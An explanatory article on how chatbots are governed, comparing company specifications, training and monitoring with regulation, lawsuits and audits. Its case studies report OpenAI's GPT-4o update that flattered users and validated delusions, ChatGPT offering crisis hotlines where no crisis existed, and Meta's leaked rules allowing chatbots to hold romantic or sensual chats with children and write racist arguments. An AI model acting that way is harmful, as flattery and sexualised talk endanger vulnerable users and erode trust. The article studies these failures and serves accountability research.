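# Internal and external governance of chatbots: company design and monitoring, regulation and industry standards compared

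## What internal and external governance mean for a chatbot

A chatbot is software that holds a dialogue with a person in text or speech. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a statistical model trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the organisation that offers the chatbot to users. US state laws often call the deployer the "operator". The developer and deployer are often the same company. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. A bank that uses another company's model for the chatbot on its website is only a deployer.

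Internal governance is what developers and deployers do under their own authority. They write rules for the chatbot, train it, test it and monitor it in use. External governance consists of rules and checks that these companies do not control, which come from legislatures, regulators, courts, independent auditors and technical standards bodies.

### From specification to live monitoring

Work on a chatbot's conduct usually starts with a behaviour specification, the company's written statement of how the chatbot should and should not respond. OpenAI first released its version, the Model Spec, in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the text ranks instructions by authority. Hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, apply to everyone. Users can override defaults, so a user who asks for a mocking "roast" can generally get one despite the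 default against abuse. Anyone on OpenAI's staff can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. Outsiders have no vote, but they can read the text and send comments, which the company credits for many revisions.

OpenAI also aims for the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months in the future. It concedes that its models do not yet fully match the specification, partly because training can accidentally instil the wrong behaviour and can never cover every situation. A reader can therefore use the Model Spec to show that a particular answer was a fault, but not to find out how often that fault occurs.

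The company also decides whether to publish the document that describes its chatbot's values. *Claude's new constitution*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), recounts how an outsider, Richard Weiss, got Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values in late 2025. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, and in January 2026 it published the full text as *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues.

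Training makes the chatbot behave more or less as the written intention describes. In the common method, people rate or compare sample answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot's behaviour therefore reflects the raters' tastes and the instructions they were given. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic adds a stage in which the chatbot criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. Outside experts take part at the developer's invitation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one such arrangement with ThroughLine, an online crisis support organisation, on how the chatbot should respond when a user talks about self-harm.

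Everyone else sees very little of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, and found training data among the most opaque topics. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of that fall may be because the researchers rewrote many indicators and added new companies, but several developers had also stopped disclosing things they used to disclose.

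The developer tests the model before release. Anthropic's staff try out conversations on subjects such as child exploitation and self-harm, including ambiguous requests and long exchanges. Other Claude models grade the answers, and people check the grading. Government bodies and private firms help test for the gravest risks, such as help with weapons. The results go into a system card, a report that accompanies each new model family. Such testing can catch problems before they reach users. Anthropic says it found that a tool for operating computers could help spammers, and that it built new detection methods before launch. Outsiders are poorly placed to check such accounts. Wan and colleagues found that developers often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat their tests, and that only some gave outside evaluators access before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training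 data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

The next layer is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before the user's first message. A deployer can rewrite it without retraining the model. A business that rents a model from a developer writes its own prompt, within the developer's hard rules, and its customers normally never see it. Anthropic publishes system prompts for its own chatbot. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT, but users have to trust that it keeps this promise.

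Once the chatbot is live, the company monitors its use. At Anthropic, classifiers (models that each look for one type of violation) run during conversations. When a classifier flags something, the company can add instructions that steer the answer, stop the answer, warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account. Staff also group large numbers of conversations by topic and summarize them to find patterns that no single conversation would reveal.

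The gap between the company and outsiders is widest here. The company can look across millions of conversations, while users see only their own and researchers see only what volunteers share. Wan and colleagues list usage data and the effects of use, along with training data, among the areas where companies are opaque. They also found that companies selling mainly to consumers are less open than those selling to businesses. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes any point in this process where an outsider has a veto.

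### The instruments outside the company

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It sets duties for every company within its scope, ideally before anything has gone wrong, and specifies who enforces them. Some statutes include a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue over a breach without waiting for the state to act. A regulator's order applies the law to one company. It can require the company to hand over records, change a feature, pay a fine or stop offering the service in the regulator's jurisdiction. An order can come much faster than a new law, but the regulator can order only what its legal powers allow.

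A lawsuit usually starts after an injury. It is particularly useful because a court can make the company produce internal records, which few other outsiders can do. It may end in damages, an order to change the product, or a settlement that leaves much of the record private.

A technical standard is an agreed description of how to do something, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A certificate is an outside assessor's statement that a company meets a standard. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. This certificate covers how the company organises its work, so it does not guarantee that any given answer is safe. An independent audit is broader than a certificate. An outside body examines the company's conduct against stated criteria, which may come from a standard or a statute.

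In co-regulation, which falls between public and private rule-making, industry helps write the detailed rules and a public authority backs and enforces them. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes a code for checkout scanners in Australian supermarkets, negotiated by retailers, a public regulator and consumer groups. If the scanner charged the wrong price, the shopper got the item free. Customers enforced the rule themselves, because any of them could spot a breach and had a reason to complain. Such a rule is much harder to arrange for chatbots, because users often cannot tell that anything has gone wrong.

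### Why anyone trusts companies to check themselves

The argument over internal and external control is much older than chatbots. Ayres and Braithwaite considered the contest between strong state regulation and deregulation sterile, and their case for self-regulation rests largely on the better access that a company's own inspectors have. One American drug company's headquarters normally sent three inspectors to an Australian subsidiary twice a year, and they arrived unannounced and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and employees knew in advance. An American drug executive told Braithwaite that his officers answered only the questions government inspectors put to them, while the company's own inspectors could ask anyone anything.

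A company that knows where its problems are may still not want to fix them. Voluntary programmes stop many violations that cost the company money, the two authors argued, but management will commonly ignore advice that would hurt long-term profits. They proposed enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules and a regulator approves them or sends them back. An internal compliance group does most of the inspecting, the state audits that group, and breaking the company's rules is punishable by law. If management overrules the compliance director, the director must tell the regulator or face criminal liability.

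For chatbots, this would mean that a regulator approves the behaviour specification and a head of safety reports every overruled warning about a launch. OpenAI's Model Spec provides the first element, rules the company wrote for itself, but OpenAI does not describe any of the others.

In *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman divides governance into three levels. Engineering teams keep audit trails and test for bias. The organisation around them secures its leaders' commitment to safety, reports failures and near misses, and runs internal review boards. Independent oversight takes place at the third level, the industry. This scheme usefully splits "internal" governance in two, since a team may test a product well and the managers above it may still release it despite the results.

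Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, argued for internal audits of AI systems in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). They pointed out that outside auditors can usually examine only a system's outputs, and tend to arrive after release, when the harm has begun. Employees can inspect training data and unfinished models, and can recommend dropping a project. The authors acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine, and that an audit can become reputation management.

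Two years later Inioluwa Deborah Raji, the lead author, and different colleagues argued in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu et al., 2022) that policymakers relied far too heavily on audits that companies commission, pay for and control. They cited Google, which had dismissed internal researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. They defined oversight as external only if the overseer has no employment or contract with the company, so a consultant the company pays does not count, even if described as a "third party". They also did not treat every outsider as competent. The US government's tests of face recognition overlooked differences between demographic groups for years, until an independent audit, Gender Shades, exposed them.

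The basic case for internal governance is that companies have the knowledge and access, and can act before a product reaches anyone. The case for external governance is that outsiders are independent, and some can compel companies to act. A journalist or an academic, however, may be entirely independent and still have no way to make a company reply.

### What it takes to hold a company to account

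In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If no consequences are possible, the actor is only giving out information. Bovens was writing about public institutions in the European Union, but the definition fits companies well enough. The forum might be a court, a regulator, an auditor or the press, and the consequences might be a fine or damaging publicity.

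Several practices that are treated as accountability do not meet this test. Publishing a system card is transparency, which gives a forum information but does not oblige the company to answer questions. Inviting comments on a behaviour specification is consultation, which shapes a decision before it is made but does not judge it afterwards.

Bovens also described the "problem of many hands", in which outsiders struggle to work out who should answer for an outcome because many people contributed to it. The problem is serious for chatbots because one company trains the model, another writes the system prompt, and contractors may have rated the answers, so each can blame another.

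Four questions follow for any case in which a chatbot caused harm.

1. *Who found the harm?* Nobody can demand an explanation of something they do not know about, and the company's monitoring gives it by far the best view.
2. *Who could compel an answer?* Bovens's actor is under an obligation. A company that replies to a reporter out of courtesy can stop replying.
3. *What changed, and how fast?* This is where consequences show. Speed matters because a deployer can rewrite a system prompt at once, while a statute may take years and the chatbot goes on talking to people in the meantime.
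4. *Who outside the company checked the change?* Bovens's definition does not include this one. It comes from the work on audits, where Raji and colleagues warned in 2022 that companies can ignore an audit's findings or use a good result to disguise deeper failures. If a company announces a repair and is also the only one to test it, the public is back to taking its word.

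## OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update and the limits of a company's own testing

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much. Researchers call this fault sycophancy. It includes giving unearned praise, endorsing a user's doubts, feeding anger and urging impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two explanations the company published. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy and ran a series of tests before release, but it released the update even though experienced staff had tried the model and had doubts about it.

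### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety, compliance with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. The weight OpenAI gives each signal largely determines how the finished model behaves.

The April update combined several changes that staff had tested separately, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward signal taken from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree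 with them. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no measurements that outsiders could use to test it.

In review, the model generally did well on offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions that staff run before release. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the release process did not yet include their work.

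The company also had experienced staff talk to the model, an exercise it calls a "vibe check". Some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over their impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

A bigger A/B test might well have given the same result, because the test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like sycophantic ones, at least at first. OpenAI first explained the problem by saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records a person's reaction to one answer, and the same person may feel differently after a month of flattery.

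### What the staff had noticed

The most detailed outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, by the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Four employees said that people who tried the new version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day, and that rate of return had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI wrote in its own explanation that the testers liked the model, but did not mention that they came back more often.

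The two accounts also differ on what the staff said. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said this team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem among themselves but nobody recorded it as a formal finding. An outsider would need the internal messages to settle the matter, and a newspaper cannot force OpenAI to release them.

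Earlier signs had come in March 2025, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

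OpenAI also had research that should have made it cautious about counting return visits as success. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Even so, a product team cannot assume that a rise in daily use means users are better off.

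### The rollback and the promises

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and it told one user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

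The complaints helped because this kind of flattery is easy to recognise. Users are much less likely to report a fault when the chatbot is encouraging their delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The count cannot show how many of these crises the chatbot caused, or how many involved the withdrawn update.

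The rollback did not remove the problem. Altman had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, released in late March, was one of them, although OpenAI described it as more balanced. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, a less validating default model, came out only in August.

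In its second explanation, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour by a model, including personality problems, as a reason to stop a release, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the A/B test results look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can check whether the announcements appear, but not whether a tester's doubts now stop a release. In Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, the regulator would hear of an overruled warning, but OpenAI named no outsider who would.

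The pressure to favour usage also continued. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all staff in October 2025 that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

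### New safeguards for people in distress and for teenagers

OpenAI announced most of its new protections after August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died that April, sued the company. That month, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, the kind in which a distressed person may have come to depend on the chatbot.

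One response was routing, in which ChatGPT passes a sensitive message to a different model from the one in use, a plan set out in OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported OpenAI's claim that its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, apply safety guidelines more consistently. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Turley explained that the system decides message by message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT says which model is active if the user asks. Users can therefore notice a switch, but nobody outside OpenAI can count the messages that should have triggered one and did not.

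Parental controls followed on 29 September. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off features such as voice and memory. If the system detects a possible risk of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case and alerts the parent by email, text message and phone notification when it sees signs of acute distress. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it would sometimes raise a false alarm, but considered this better than staying silent. The controls only work if the accounts are linked, and the teenager can unlink them at any time, although the parent is notified.

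Since January 2026 OpenAI has also tried to work out which users are under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals its model uses, including how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is active, patterns of use and the age the person stated. When the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the teenage protections. Adults placed under these protections by mistake can prove their age by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

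OpenAI gave no error rates for age prediction in that announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the system had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. If that rate applied to all of them, ChatGPT would treat about 12 million minors as adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints about the opposite error, from adults stuck with the teenage settings. Making the system more likely to classify users as minors would reduce the first error but increase the second.

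### How OpenAI produced its October 2025 figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gave the company's first estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress. The company also claimed that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesired answers by 65% to 80%. The figures come from three different kinds of measurement.

| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
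|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Estimated fall in undesired answers in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Score on OpenAI's automated test, previous GPT-5 and new GPT-5 | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

The first two rows are estimates from real conversations. OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of distress and a good response to it, and measured conversations against them. The 0.15% for suicide is the share of people whose conversations in a given week contained explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The groups overlap, and the company warned that the estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

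The 65–80% fall compares the October model with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. It covers all answers that did not fully comply with OpenAI's own guides, including minor shortcomings as well as dangerous answers. OpenAI did not give the starting rate for real use, so a 65% fall could mean that undesired answers went from ten in a hundred to three or four, or from one in a hundred to about one in three hundred.

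For the third row, psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. They agreed on whether an answer was acceptable in 71% to 77% of cases, a modest rate, since two people flipping coins would agree half the time. OpenAI called these clinicians independent, but they came from a network it had assembled, and they also wrote model answers and advised on its approach. They would not easily count as external overseers in Raji and colleagues' sense.

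OpenAI chose the conversations for the automated tests, more than 1,000 in each area, because they were likely to produce bad answers, so the results do not describe ordinary use. They also show a larger improvement than the clinicians' ratings. On psychosis and mania, failures on the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%, while the clinicians saw a drop of 39% against an older model. The two sets of conversations differed, so the results need not conflict, but the gap is a reason to trust the automated grader a little less.

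Outsiders could test the chatbot, and some found progress. Psychiatrists at Stanford who worked with Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for children, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o and gave more specific advice, but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT also found clear improvement in simulated crises. In November, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that ChatGPT and three rival chatbots handled explicit talk of suicide better than before but still failed to recognise other conditions common among young people. None of these groups could check the 0.15%, or the fall in real use, because only OpenAI has the conversations.

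OpenAI has since worked on risks that emerge gradually. It now gives the model short safety summaries of relevant earlier context. In May 2026 it reported, again from its own testing, that safe responses by its newer default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, had improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases.

### Why most alarms can be false

Hill and Valentino-DeVries put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million people a week in late 2025. The 0.15% who show explicit signs of suicidal planning amount to 1.2 million people.

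Suppose a detector catches 95% of the people in the first group and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These rates are invented for illustration, and OpenAI has not said that its system achieves them. The detector would find 1.14 million people at risk and miss 60,000. It would also wrongly flag about 8 million of the other 798.8 million people. Of the roughly 9.1 million people flagged in total, only about one in eight would be at risk.

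The trade-off is between recall, the share of people at risk whom the detector finds (here 95%), and precision, the share of flags that are right (here about 12.5%). OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a footnote to its October figures, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The company could make the detector stricter. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of people not at risk but caught 70% of those at risk, false alarms would fall to about 800,000 and roughly half the flags would be right. But it would miss 360,000 people at risk instead of 60,000. Better technology can improve both numbers, but any given detector requires a trade-off between missed people and false alarms, and OpenAI decides how to make it.

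The same arithmetic applies to the 0.15% estimate. If OpenAI had just counted the first detector's flags, it would have estimated that about 1.1% of users were at risk, more than seven times the true share in the example. It must have used a more precise method or corrected for errors, but it did not publish the error rates with the estimate.

How sensitive a detector should be depends on what happens after it flags a message. If ChatGPT only shows a helpline number or passes the message to a more careful model, a false alarm does little harm, and it makes sense to catch as many people as possible. Alerting a parent has more serious drawbacks. It reveals something about a private conversation, sometimes to a parent who is part of the danger to the teenager. It may also frighten the family for no reason, and a parent who has received several false alarms may ignore a true one.

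Human review can remove many false alarms, but only if there are enough reviewers. Reviewing nine million flags a week at two minutes each would take about 7,600 full-time staff. There are far fewer linked teenage accounts, though OpenAI has not said how many. Even so, a "small team" can only work if software has already discarded most of the doubtful cases, which will include some real ones.

A mistaken call to the police is worse, since it can bring officers to the home of someone in no danger. In August 2025 OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. The next month it said it was working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. It does refer threats against other people to the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment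 to community safety*. If such threats are rarer than signs of suicidal planning, the detector in the example would be right less than one time in eight. OpenAI therefore needs to investigate closely before each referral, and it says it does.

### What outsiders found when they tested the alerts

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI combined its protections for minors into a single set of settings, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The settings switch on automatically when a user gives an age between 13 and 17 or the system estimates that the user is under 18. OpenAI also promised to alert parents about eating disorders and began publishing results of tests for under-18 users in its system cards. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, welcomed the approach but listed information that nobody outside the company had, including how many families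 had linked accounts and how often the system failed to send an alert.

Their organisation, the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, had been testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts since July, and it repeated the same prompts after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports on more than 4,000 prompts.

To test the alerts, its staff created more than a dozen new accounts for invented teenagers and linked each to a parent's account. The invented teenagers spoke explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour, but no parent received an alert. Two older accounts, on which testers had tried hundreds of prompts over several weeks, produced four alerts in total. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two after the launch arrived within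 an hour of testing on the relevant topics.

OpenAI replied that an account needs to have been linked for about three hours before alerts work. A representative told Tech Times UK (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026) that the delay comes from checking that the adult is the parent, and that the company has committed to sending alerts within an hour once the accounts are linked. This explains some of the missing alerts. The institute stood by its findings and answered that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than three hours, but it did not say how many.

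The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. Four alerts are weak evidence for this, but it would explain the results, and waiting for repeated signs is one way to avoid false alarms. If the institute is right, an alert would be less likely when a teenager mentions suicide for the first time.

ChatGPT's answers improved in some ways after the launch and worsened in others. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its answers to those prompts before the launch and 23% after. On the prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share fell from 88% to 77%. The share of answers urging the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The institute's experts found much of the advice clinically sound, and ChatGPT generally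 refused to help with self-harm. But it also offered crisis resources when there was no crisis, including in 27 of 30 answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which could teach teenagers to skip over them.

ChatGPT's age prediction did badly when testers posing as young teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. The testers talked about middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers, but the accounts never moved to the teenage settings. A week may be too short to test a system that looks at patterns over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* tells users that predictions can change, but a 13-year-old would keep using the adult version in the meantime.

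The test's two rounds took place one after the other, so a change in the underlying model could explain some of the differences. The test was also limited to accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the institute's funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates. OpenAI had also consulted Common Sense Media on its parental controls. Despite these ties to the industry, the institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

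OpenAI saw a draft before publication and has since disclosed the three-hour requirement on its help pages. The institute also asked OpenAI to publish what triggers an alert and how long an alert should take, and to share data with independent researchers. Those data would show how often alerts fail among real families, which tests with invented teenagers cannot establish, but the institute has no power to make OpenAI release the data.

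## Meta's internal chatbot rules and how they were exposed

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, kept its rules for chatbots confidential, whereas OpenAI had published the rule against sycophancy that its April 2025 update broke. The public learned what Meta's rules allowed in August 2025, when Reuters reported on a leaked copy.

### What the rules allowed

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and covered both the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on the company's platforms. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, staff and contractors used it to decide which answers to treat as acceptable when building and training the models. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Answers that met the standards were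 not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

These rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One sample answer marked as acceptable praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules did prohibit describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes another rule against describing sexual actions to a child during role play. But the first prohibition did not cover children aged 13 or older, and 13 is the minimum age on Meta's platforms.

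The rules also covered topics other than children. Despite a general ban on hate speech, they allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could also invent a story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the story was untrue. Yet it could not say "I recommend" when giving legal, medical or financial advice, so Meta was able to set strict limits where it saw a risk.

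After Reuters sent questions, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the passages were erroneous and contradicted the company's policies, and admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the revised document.

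The approvers of the 200-page document may not have read every example, in which case Meta's review was much weaker than the list of approvers suggests. If they did read the examples, "error" is the wrong word, because they approved them knowingly.

Before the leak, The Wall Street Journal had found Meta's chatbots flirting and engaging in sexual role play with teenagers, and Fast Company had found that some of the sexually suggestive ones resembled children. The leak showed that Meta's own rules permitted some of this behaviour.

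### How a rulebook reaches the model

A rulebook like this one mostly affects a chatbot through the people who rate its answers. Suppose that in a test conversation a 14-year-old tells the chatbot she loves it, and the model produces two replies, one that kindly turns her down and one that returns her affection. If the rulebook bans romance with minors, the contractor rating them marks the second reply as a violation, and the reward model learns to give similar replies a low score. If the rulebook allows romance, both replies pass, and the contractor picks whichever seems warmer or more natural, which may well be the second. Training then pushes the chatbot towards romantic replies, even without an instruction to flirt with children.

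If a company uses the same rulebook to label examples for its classifiers and to grade tests before release, the tests will not reveal a bad rule, because an answer that follows the rule passes.

Deleting a passage also does not retrain the model. Contractors will rate new answers differently, but a chatbot trained under the old rule may keep giving the same kinds of answers until the company retrains it or blocks them in some other way. The quickest fix is to add an instruction to the system prompt, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on such instructions. Some studies found that stating values explicitly made unsafe answers less frequent. Others found that models follow values their developers built in, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values added later.

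### Senators, attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry the day after the Reuters report and asked Meta for every draft of the standards and the names of those responsible. Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, again urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots. He pointed out that Meta supposedly bars children from its platforms, yet its staff had written rules for how chatbots should talk to them. The leak also helped California pass SB 243, a law on companion chatbots.

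Later in August, 44 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, warned Meta and other chatbot companies in a letter that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children (*Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*). In December 2025 dozens of attorneys general wrote again, this time about sycophantic and delusional answers, and asked for independent audits that the auditors could publish without the company's permission. Companies are free to ignore such letters, but the letters have some force because attorneys general can sue.

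On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from users' engagement, approve chatbot characters, test for harm to children before and after release, and enforce age limits. The FTC used its power under section 6(b) of its founding act to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies must reply but do not have to change their products, and the public does not see the replies unless the FTC publishes a report. That can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024.

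Meta changed its products sooner than that, moving within weeks of the leak to block its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers (The Decoder, 2025). In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to AI characters, its chatbots with invented personalities, until it had a new version ready. The suspension covered people who had given a minor's birthday and those Meta's software flagged as suspected minors (Newser, *Teens Can Say Goodbye to AI Characters on Meta*). Teenagers kept access to the Meta AI assistant, which the leaked standards had also covered.

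The suspension came a week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over harm to children. Meta may have acted because of the trial, the leak or its own research, but it is unclear from the announcement which. No outside body had ordered the suspension, so Meta could end it whenever it chose.

### What the states won in court

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, long before the leak, mainly over Facebook and Instagram. Because a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, the New Mexico Department of Justice sued over how Meta itself designed its products. That approach suits chatbots well, since the company's own model generates the text. When Reuters asked about the leaked rules, Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek made the same distinction between hosting troubling content and producing it, though she said the legal questions were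 still open.

In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second trial without a jury. On 6 August he ruled in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026) that Meta contributed to a public nuisance, a harm to the community as a whole. Most of the evidence concerned features such as endless scrolling and algorithms that recommended children's accounts to adults. On chatbots, the judge cited testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse them for sexualised interactions.

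The judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to change its products. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL NewsRadio, Meta must prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. It must also prevent adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss a sexualised interaction with a child. The order came a year after Meta voluntarily deleted its permission for such conversations.

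That duty is not yet secure. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that the measures apply only in New Mexico, that Meta has no deadline for introducing them and that it will appeal. Many of the measures also depend on knowing which users are children, and federal privacy law limits what a court can make Meta ask of children under 13.

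The much larger settlement of 26 August 2026 does not contain the chatbot ban. Meta agreed with a coalition of more than 50 attorneys general to pay up to $18 billion over ten years. It also agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for minors, a block on use at night, stronger age checks and an independent auditor to check its compliance for five years. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) lists the main terms, none of which concerns chatbots. The California Attorney General described the lawsuit as concerning features of Instagram and Facebook that drive compulsive use. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, said he had hoped that a national deal would include "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors".

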